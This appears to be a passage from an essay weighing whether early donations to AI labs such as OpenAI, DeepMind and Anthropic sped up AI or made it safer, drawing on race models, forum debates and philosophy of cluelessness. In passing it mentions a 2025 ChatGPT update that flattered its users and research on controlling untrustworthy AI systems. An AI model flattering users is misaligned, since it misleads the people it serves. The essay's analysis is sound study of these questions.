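| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Mostly, through investors | A board seat until late 2023 | Legitimacy | No, OpenAI already existed |
| Safety researchers at OpenAI | Yes, perhaps months later | Methods that labs still use | People | Indirectly, since several of them started Anthropic |
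| Investment in Anthropic | Probably in Tallinn's case, less surely in FTX's | Almost none through the shares | Legitimacy, and money in FTX's case | Yes |
| Policy grants | In part | Through staff, until the government changed | People | No |

The hardest money to replace came early and in small amounts. Hardly anyone else would have paid Yudkowsky in 2005 or given Hassabis $2 million in 2010, while the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic already knew many rich people who took them seriously. The amount of money is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI probably receives a disproportionate share of the criticism.

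The donors' formal influence over the labs did not last. Musk lost a fight for control of OpenAI, Google refused to give DeepMind more independence, and OpenAI's staff and investors reversed the board's firing of Sam Altman within five days. The labs came to need far more money than any of these donors would give, so the donors had little bargaining power. Their influence on people lasted longer. Researchers whom the early donors trained or persuaded now work in labs, universities and governments, though no donor can tell them what to do.

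The effect on legitimacy is the hardest of the three to estimate, partly because it includes things that might have happened but didn't. Taking a seat on OpenAI's board made Open Philanthropy unlikely to lead any campaign against the lab. In 2017 it was one of the few organisations that might have persuaded talented people worried about AI that nobody should be trying to build AGI, though it might never have tried, or might have failed.

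### What replaceable money can change

If someone else would have funded these bets anyway, as donors often argue, the money did not speed up AI, but it did not make AI safer either, because a lab with the same budget, staff and plans will behave the same way whoever owns its shares. Habryka noticed this tension in the defence of RLHF, and it applies to every bet in the table. Donors who use this defence can claim to have made AI safer only if something that came with the money affected safety alone.

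Suppose OpenAI had an 80% chance of raising the same $30 million elsewhere, just as quickly. Then Open Philanthropy's grant sped the lab up, on average, by only a fifth as much as $30 million could. But the grant also put Karnofsky on the board, and an ordinary investor would not have sent someone like him, so nearly everything he achieved there counts as an effect of the grant.

Conditions on a sale can also reduce risk without speeding up AI. Because Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind, Google's money was replaceable, and Hassabis could insist on an ethics agreement. The effect of an early hire depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. If a researcher who worries about AI takes one of a lab's first jobs from an equally good engineer who doesn't, the lab moves no faster but has one more person who might object to a reckless release. If she is much better than the engineer, she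 also speeds up the lab.

All of this depends on the donor or researcher acting differently than a replacement would have, and on the lab being unable to ignore them. The secrecy of DeepMind's agreement and the failure to remove Altman cast doubt on the second condition.

A donor who gives money with no vote and no conditions, as FTX did, cannot separate its effect on safety from its effect on the speed of AI development. The two effects are also linked when one invention makes a model both safer and easier to sell. If another company would have developed RLHF a year later, Christiano's team brought both benefits forward by a year. The gain for safety then depends on whether researchers used that year to work on harder problems, and for the most part they could not.

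Another problem with Tallinn's hope of displacing investors who don't care about safety is that they can put their money elsewhere. If the investors who missed Anthropic's $124 million round put half that sum into other AI companies, the industry as a whole gained $62 million. That money would matter little if it went to companies making customer-service software, but investors who wanted to back Anthropic in 2021 were presumably interested in frontier labs, where it would matter more.

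### A break-even test

A simple formula helps to compare the good and the harm:

*Net reduction in risk = risk removed by added safety − (risk added per lost week × weeks lost)*

A lost week means one week less to prepare before dangerous AI arrives. Nobody knows how much that raises the risk of a catastrophe. If, for illustration, losing a year would raise it by 2 percentage points, each lost week would add about 0.04 points. The table applies this rate to the speed-up estimates from the argument over OpenAI, then shows how much of the added risk would be due to a particular grant if it caused 5% of each speed-up.

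| Estimated speed-up | Risk added | Share of a grant that caused 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 weeks (Christiano, for ChatGPT) | 0.04–0.15 points | 0.002–0.008 points |
| 8–16 weeks (Habryka, for ChatGPT) | 0.3–0.6 points | 0.015–0.03 points |
| 6 months to 3 years (a safety researcher, for everyone at OpenAI with similar motives) | 1–6 points | 0.05–0.3 points |

On Habryka's estimate, such a grant has to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by at most 0.03 percentage points to break even, for example from 10% to 9.97%. One good board decision could plausibly do that, and nobody would be able to detect the change.

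The 2-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation, and the true number could be much higher. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the last stretch of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative baseline, three labs race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Slowing all three by a month would lower that chance by about 2.2 points, which is 13 times the monthly figure assumed above. At that rate, losing one to four weeks would add roughly 0.5 to 2 points.

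Gan's result depends on safety researchers learning a lot each month. If they learned nothing, delay would make matters worse in his model, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems. Delay could still give governments time to act, which gives pessimists about safety research, such as MIRI's leaders, one reason to want a halt. Someone who expects little from safety research or governments has no strong reason to mind losing a week.

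The harm from a speed-up also depends on which week of safety research is lost. If the safety field grows with time, as students finish their doctorates, then bringing AGI forward by a week removes a week near the end, when a large field could be studying systems close to the dangerous ones. If the field grows mainly because AI becomes impressive, then a speed-up in 2018 also brings in new researchers sooner, and the lost week is one from 2018, when perhaps a few dozen people worked on the problem. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and rapidly afterwards, which fits the second explanation better and suggests that the early speed-ups did less harm than a speed-up of the same length would do today.

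### A 0.001% speed-up against 5% more alignment

Two people tried a version of this test in the forum thread that Remmelt began. Nick Laing argued that Open Philanthropy's grant could be strongly harmful even if it had contributed only 0.001% to speeding up the race. The safety researcher who had called it the funder's best grant replied that it would be "an amazingly good trade" if the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment.

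With illustrative numbers, he is right by a wide margin. If dangerous AI was ten years away when OpenAI got the money, a 0.001% speed-up brings it forward by 53 minutes. If each year of earlier arrival adds 2 percentage points of risk, those 53 minutes add 0.0002 points, or two chances in a million. If all of OpenAI's alignment work lowers the risk by 1 point, and 5% more focus on that work produces 5% more of the benefit, the grant removes 0.05 points of risk, or 250 times what it adds.

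Laing liked the argument but suggested a speed-up of 0.1% instead. He instinctively thought this would outweigh the extra focus on safety, though he was unsure enough that a decent counterargument could change his mind. A 0.1% speed-up is nearly four days and adds 0.02 points, so the grant's benefit is still two and a half times its harm. That margin is too small to rely on when the inputs are made up. "5% more focused" is also ambiguous. If OpenAI spent a tenth of its effort on alignment, the phrase could mean a rise from 10% to 10.5% or from 10% to 15%, and the larger rise is worth ten times as much.

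The researcher himself thought the real speed-up was "way, way more" than 0.001%, mostly because the grant encouraged people to work at OpenAI. If the grant caused 5% of the speed-up he attributed to such people, it brought AGI forward by between nine days and eight weeks and added 0.05 to 0.3 points of risk. The extra focus on alignment, which he put at 0.05 points, would barely offset the low end of that added risk. His case for the grant therefore depends on the safety work and influence of the people who joined as well as on the board seat, as he recognised.

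Carlsmith and Remmelt, who make the strongest published arguments for and against Anthropic, disagree mostly about the benefit of a lab's safety research, so better estimates of the speed-up would not settle their dispute. If that research achieves nothing, as Remmelt believes, any speed-up is too much.

Carlsmith's case would be stronger with evidence that other labs adopt a careful lab's practices and that those practices work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness was limited. It also warned that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals.

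### The cost of one more lab

One of the critics' main complaints is that a new lab changes how the existing ones behave, which counting weeks doesn't capture. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled a simple version of this two years before OpenAI opened. In the model, each team has a skill level and chooses a caution level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution builds AI first. Its caution level is the probability that the AI works safely, and otherwise there is a disaster.

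Suppose no team knows its own skill or its rivals' skill, and skill can vary as much as caution can. Suppose also that every team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. A team's recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and it is less likely to win in a larger field, so it has less reason to be careful.

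The teams' attitudes matter as much as their number. If three teams minded a rival's success only half as much, the risk would fall from 67% to 33%. A donor could use this to defend funding a third lab whose founders would be fairly content to see someone else succeed. OpenAI's founders were set on beating Google, so they added a team and probably increased the enmity between teams.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than recklessness, extra teams can reduce the risk. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and they seldom win against many rivals. With one set of inputs, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Frontier labs seem unlikely to fit these conditions, since they test each other's products and hire each other's staff, and so have a fair idea of who is ahead.

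In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The risk rises because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates and, with more rivals, has more customers to win by arriving early. It levels off because the labs are by then putting as much computing power into research as the model allows.

If that is roughly right, the people who helped start DeepMind and OpenAI bear more responsibility than those who backed Anthropic, which joined an already crowded field. The effect could also be large compared with that of lost weeks. In Gan's model, the third lab adds 22 points of risk, so a donor who made its existence one percentage point more likely would add 0.22 points, equal to nearly six lost weeks at 2 points a year. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a very pessimistic model beside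 a milder assumption, and because the model treats labs as identical when real ones differ greatly.

An experiment with people adds some evidence to that from mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. Volunteers in a short game have much less at stake than Google does, but Google's merger of its two laboratories to catch up after ChatGPT is at least consistent with the finding.

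### Does safety research slow a race or feed it?

Donors who paid for safety research outside the labs added no competitor and little speed directly, but their money may still have sped up AI. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by racing harder and putting more computing power into capabilities. When he makes safety research 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach if the labs kept their old pace. Across the improvements he tried, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain, so the research is still well worth having.

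Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and both risk ruin whenever the leading firm gets ahead of what researchers know how to make safe. The firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves out of self-interest when it is high, with the leader pausing until safety research catches up. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, although it never rules out a race.

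The models differ partly because Gan's labs pick one pace and keep to it, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Real labs respond to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful model, but they can also hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can keep a new system secret for a while, because it can build a longer lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), poor monitoring produces a war of attrition, in which both firms would like to stop but each waits for the other to stop first.

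This counts in favour of grants for ways to check what labs are doing, which were among the few policy goals that Open Philanthropy came to support. It is also a reason to doubt that private influence is enough, because a director who persuades one lab to be careful does not help its rivals see that it is doing so.

### Cautious leaders and gradual progress

The break-even test assumes that a lost week is always bad, but some people who worry about AI disagree. A common argument in OpenAI's early years was that computer chips would keep improving whether or not anyone built large models. If labs had waited until 2030 to scale up, they could have gone from weak systems to very powerful ones almost at once. By starting sooner, they gave everyone years to study models that were flawed but not yet dangerous. The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users was one failure that researchers were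 better off seeing early.

A weakness of this argument is that chips did not improve independently of AI development. ChatGPT's success brought in money for new data centres and better processors, so scaling up early also made more hardware available later. The early start may still have made progress more gradual than it would otherwise have been, but it did not just bring forward a fixed set of surprising advances.

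Supporters usually add that it is better for cautious people to be in front. Fudenberg and Koh's work gives this argument some support. The firms in their model care only about their own profits, but the two economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to everyone else. Tallinn had hoped to put people who cared in charge of the leading labs.

In 2026 those people finally said something close to what he wanted. Amodei called for developers to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. All four men had taken part in the early bets, Musk as a donor and the others as founders the donors had backed. Four executives with no interest in AI safety seem unlikely to have done the same, and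 this is probably the best evidence so far that it mattered who ran the labs.

But they said it after a decade of racing each other, and agreeing was easier than stopping. Even before the September statements, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported that no lab thought it could slow down alone. On 29 September six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

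In his model, a rule that binds every lab would reduce the risk far more than one careful company could. With no cap on the delay, the best common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% by lengthening the race from 18 months to 69. A rule that delayed the labs by at most a year would cut it to 47%. If the early bets made such a rule more or less likely, that effect could easily outweigh the weeks counted in the break-even test.

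The money may have both reduced risk and sped up AI. ChatGPT made the public and politicians pay attention to AI while the systems were still fairly weak, which gave legislators an early chance to act. It also helped create an industry rich enough to put $100 million into a political fund that campaigns against strict rules. The donors' friends at the labs could help in that fight if they asked for limits on their own companies, but so far the laws passed in California and New York mostly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

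## How far these verdicts can be trusted

People tend to judge the early bets by the latest news. For example, several comments in the EA Forum discussion that Remmelt started in July 2023 assess Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI at different times.

### One grant, five verdicts

| Date of comment | Verdict | What it rested on | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | Quite likely the funder's best grant | The influence that came with a board seat | Three of the four directors who fired Altman in November left the board |
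| 5 July 2023 | It has paid off | OpenAI's new promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment | OpenAI had not kept the promise by May 2024 |
| 18 November 2023 | The promise is less impressive than it sounds | The rapid growth of computing power | The team never got close to the promised share |
| About 18 November 2023 | Perhaps a major blunder, perhaps one of the best decisions ever | Altman's firing, with the outcome still open | Altman returned within days |
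| 18 November 2023, 5:36 p.m. Pacific time | Still a good bet | The value of having cautious people on the board | Altman returned within days |

The last commenter evidently felt that a verdict on the grant should include the time of day it was made. The commenter worried that Altman and Brockman might start a less careful lab, or that they might come back and remove the safety-minded directors. The second is roughly what happened.

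The promise of computing power did not last much longer. It was meant for the Superalignment team, a group of about 25. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, although the team's total computing power never came near 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to step up its safety work to match each new model, mostly by testing the models it was building. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

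One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have gone until mid-2026 without clearly breaking its commitment. The commenter who thought the grant had been worthwhile was relying on a number that OpenAI had not defined.

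Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's fight with Altman, and sources also said the team had lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to get it chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the attempt to remove Altman, in which the grant's board seat played a part, helped destroy the benefit that someone had praised the grant for in July. If the shortage was already severe by then, that benefit was small to begin with.

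### Three questions in one verdict

When the commenter who feared a blunder wrote about "this decision", someone had to ask whether that meant the grant or the use of the board seat to fire Altman. Less obviously, people were also answering different questions about the grant. Calling it a good bet means that the decision was sound given what Open Philanthropy knew in 2017, while saying that it has paid off refers to its effects so far. The fear of a blunder was about the eventual effects of the grant or the firing.

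Later events are poor evidence on whether the decision was sound. In an argument on LessWrong, a critic called the grant so obviously bad that people should think less of everyone who made it, partly because the board had failed to get rid of Altman. A defender replied that betting markets had thought Altman might well stay out. If he had, the critic would hardly have called the board seat's effect underwhelming. I find the defender's point hard to dispute, but it only rebuts a bad argument against the grant.

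What people said before they knew the outcome is better evidence. Ben Hoffman publicly objected in 2017 that OpenAI's existence made an arms race more likely. A sound decision also has to be better than the alternatives. The LessWrong critic estimated that $30 million could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 budget. Given how MIRI's main research project ended, that comparison may make the grant look too good.

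The grant's effects so far can't be determined from the historical record alone, because they depend on what would have happened without it. Even someone who had attended every board meeting would have to guess what OpenAI would have done with another director in Karnofsky's place.

The grant's final effect depends on future events, any one of which could reverse the verdict. Suppose that by 2026 the grant had lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points through Karnofsky's influence and raised it by 0.03 points by speeding up OpenAI, so that on balance it did good. Then suppose that in 2028 OpenAI releases a dangerous model because the people who would have stopped it left after the fight over Altman. If that adds 0.1 points of risk, the grant did harm overall. It is just as easy to imagine that the fight made later directors more watchful and that they stop the release.

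Even the arrival of very powerful AI would not settle whether the early bets helped, because a single outcome is weak evidence about whether the risk of catastrophe changed by a few percentage points. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the bets together cut the risk from 10% to 8% or raised it to 12%. If the AI arrives and nothing terrible happens, the observer should become 51% confident that the bets helped, up from 50%. A catastrophe should lower that confidence to 40%.

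### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can judge an act by its consequences when most of them are unknown. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes both people's journeys, and then other people's. Eventually it changes when some couple conceives a child, and so which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of helping the old lady.

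Greaves argues that these effects neither die away nor cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each worth plus or minus one unit, their total will typically be about 80 units from zero, which far outweighs a good deed worth one unit. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50% confident that helping an old lady will turn out better than walking past her.

Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple and thinks it is harmless for decisions. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think either outcome is more likely. The unforeseeable effects are large but add nothing to the *expected* difference between the two acts, so we can choose based on the foreseeable benefit. This argument relies on giving equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish, a principle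 that leads to contradictions if applied everywhere. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics depends on one.

Complex cluelessness is harder to resolve. It arises when there are reasons to expect one option's indirect effects to be much better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger population that aren't symmetrical and so don't simply cancel out.

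The chip controls that former CSET staff helped to design fit this description closely, because they may have gained time but may also have made China more determined to build its own chips. Suppose an analyst can only place the chance that the controls do more good than harm somewhere between 30% and 70%. If a good outcome is worth 10 units and a bad one −10, the expected value lies anywhere from −4 to +4.

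Greaves considers what such an analyst ought to do:

- A lenient rule permits any option unless some alternative beats it on every reasonable estimate, so the analyst may support the controls or oppose them.
- A strict rule permits only an option that no alternative beats on any reasonable estimate, so the analyst may do neither.
- On a third view, there is no definite fact about which option is permissible.

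She finds the third the most promising explanation of why these choices feel so uncomfortable, when a choice between two equally good options does not. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

### Do predictable effects fade?

Even a permanent effect is no use to a planner who cannot foresee it. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines whether our ability to predict effects shrinks faster than the importance of the future grows as we look further ahead. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future.

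Many longtermist projects try to move the world into a better state and keep it there. This works only if the better state lasts and the worse one would otherwise have lasted too. If someone else would soon have made the same improvement, the project achieved little. Tarsney models both risks as events that wipe out the difference an action made. A constant yearly chance of such an event reduces the value of distant benefits much as a discount rate does.

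DeepMind shows how this works over a shorter period. Thiel's money in 2010 probably gave the company a start two or three years earlier than it would otherwise have had. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that something makes the early start irrelevant, such as a rival lab reaching the same point on its own. The chance that it still matters is then 15% in 2028 and 0.5% in 2060. If AI brings about something irreversible in 2028, the early start might have contributed to it. If nothing irreversible happens until 2060, Thiel's cheque almost certainly made no difference. (This borrows only Tarsney's mechanism. His own models concern effects more than a thousand years away, and he leaves projects that merely speed things up to one side.)

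Tarsney thinks the main obstacle to putting civilisation on a better course is ignorance rather than lack of power. Someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for doing it, with enough new science to convince the right people. This describes the early donors' situation fairly well. A few million dollars could affect which AI companies existed, but the donors did not know which ones they should want.

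The record of forecasting is not encouraging. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance for events about five years ahead, though Tarsney notes that it stayed above chance. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years after the grant.

Tarsney concludes that the case for trying to improve the distant future holds up well for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Many people distrust decisions made on that basis. Karnofsky was one of them in 2012, when he rejected the same kind of argument for donating to MIRI's predecessor.

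### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Greaves's analyst at least knows what the arguments are, but DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts from the fact that people have never thought of many of the possibilities that matter. An expected-value calculation needs a list of outcomes, so DiGiovanni adds a catch-all for the outcomes nobody has considered, and argues that there is no principled way to decide how good or bad they are.

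The possibilities people do think of are also a biased sample, drawn from friends, chance reading and whatever a community already finds interesting. DiGiovanni therefore proposes that one option is better than another only if it comes out ahead under every reasonable way of filling in the gaps, and that if neither option does, a person who cares about everyone's good equally should suspend judgement. He applies this test to work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems and finds that it does not settle whether the work is good or bad. The work might prevent a disaster, but it might also speed up capabilities or make companies complacent.

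The early donations to MIRI support his argument. A donor in 2005 could imagine that the institute would solve the problem of Friendly AI, fail to solve it, or waste the money. But the donations' largest effects may have been a conference where the founders of an AI company met their first investor, and essays that the head of another AI company later credited for that company's existence. It is hard to believe that any donor had considered these possibilities.

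But donors could have imagined some of this. Yudkowsky had set out to build AI as fast as possible before he changed his mind, so a donor could have asked whether his institute might inspire other people to try. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that its work might raise the risk of extinction, though by a different route. Some of what later looks like unawareness was a failure to ask such questions. DiGiovanni could reply that a donor can know a project might backfire somehow without knowing how likely that is.

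### The case for acting on a best estimate

The simplest reply is that people should settle on the probabilities that seem most reasonable to them and act accordingly. Greaves says this may turn out to be right. She also points out that ordinary decisions have the same structure as the ones that trouble donors. When people choose careers, decide whether to have children or vote on taxes, there are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people decide without feeling paralysed.

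A donor can't really avoid choosing, because withholding a grant also has effects nobody can foresee. Anyone who suspends judgement about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 therefore has to suspend judgement about withholding it too. If Open Philanthropy had kept the money, Musk might have absorbed OpenAI into Tesla.

There is also a dispute about how wide the range of reasonable estimates is. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable estimate puts the benefit of reducing AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. At that rate, $30 million would save 300 lives. DiGiovanni thinks Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how often such efforts could backfire. The history of these bets gives him some support, since several plausibly made the race worse. However, it does not show that a careful person in 2017 had no reason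 to prefer one grant to another.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to DiGiovanni, points to a different weakness. Everyone agrees that people can trust their best guess about some decisions, such as which route to take to work. DiGiovanni holds that they cannot trust it about what is best for the world as a whole, but it is unclear where to draw the line. The question is still open enough that Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer to his argument. Aldred had also questioned OpenAI's 20% promise in the 2023 thread.

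The reply works best as a defence of decisions. A donor who made a reasonable estimate in 2017 and acted on it was not foolish, whatever happens later. The reply gives much less support to claims in 2026 that the grant was good or bad for the world.

### What is wrong with the record

Philosophical limits aside, the evidence on these bets is worse than it had to be. Funders published few reviews of their own grants, and the review that Open Philanthropy promised of its OpenAI grant seems never to have appeared. Nick Laing took Karnofsky's garbled interview answer to mean that Karnofsky was very uncertain whether the grant's effect was good or bad.

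Directors owe their companies confidentiality, and former OpenAI employees also had a reason to stay silent. Kahn reported that people who left had to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or mentioned the clause. Altman said he had not known about the provision and OpenAI had never enforced it, but the threat could still have kept people quiet. Until the terms became public in May 2024, an outsider who noticed how few former staff criticised OpenAI could easily have mistaken their silence for a lack of complaints.

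The people who know most tend to have a stake in the answer. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Karnofsky have all defended their own decisions, and Anthropic's 2026 listing increased the financial conflicts. Critics can have stakes too, as Musk did when he sued OpenAI while running a competitor. Ignoring everyone with an interest would leave mostly people who know very little, so readers have to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest. Christiano's admission that he had badly misjudged how large a model would be needed for debate is better evidence than most of the praise and blame.

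Finally, people study the bets that became famous. Tallinn invested in more than 100 start-ups, and hardly anyone argues about most of them. There is also no comparable dispute about whether Vicarious, where Moskovitz was a director, brought AGI closer. If a donor makes 100 small bets and five change the industry, someone who studies only those five will conclude that small bets on AI are very powerful and dangerous, even though the other 95 suggest that they usually do nothing.

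### Records that would have helped

Open Philanthropy wrote down some of what it expected from the OpenAI grant. Besides its plans for Karnofsky's board seat, it hoped to improve connections between OpenAI and groups such as Bostrom's institute at Oxford. These aims were reasonable, but Open Philanthropy set no measure or date for any of them, so almost any result could count as success.

The funder's forecast for the Berkeley centre shows that it knew how to do better. For the OpenAI grant, it could have estimated the chance that the lab would raise the same money elsewhere within a year, or that it would create a for-profit company within three years. It could also have said which events would make it regret the grant. One forecast proves little, but a funder that makes fifty forecasts, each with 80% confidence, can check whether about forty come true. That would show whether its judgement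 deserved trust, even for grants whose final effects nobody can measure.

Before each important board decision, Karnofsky could have privately noted what he expected to happen with and without his intervention. An independent reviewer bound by confidentiality could have read the notes when he left and published a short verdict without the details. Notes written at the time would be much better evidence than Moskovitz's recollections six years later.

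Objections should also be dated. One participant in the LessWrong argument admitted keeping quiet as a newcomer, assuming that more experienced people had good reasons they could not share. A funder could ask several sceptics to write down their predictions before a large grant and publish them afterwards, whether or not the predictions were right.

Donors could have made a real comparison for grants to students and researchers. If the organisers of the 2015 competition had chosen by lottery among the proposals close to the funding line and followed the funded and rejected applicants for ten years, they would have learned how many of the rejected applicants went into AI safety anyway. Donors could have learned a good deal about fellowships this way, but the method needs many similar applicants, so it could not have helped them decide whether to fund OpenAI.
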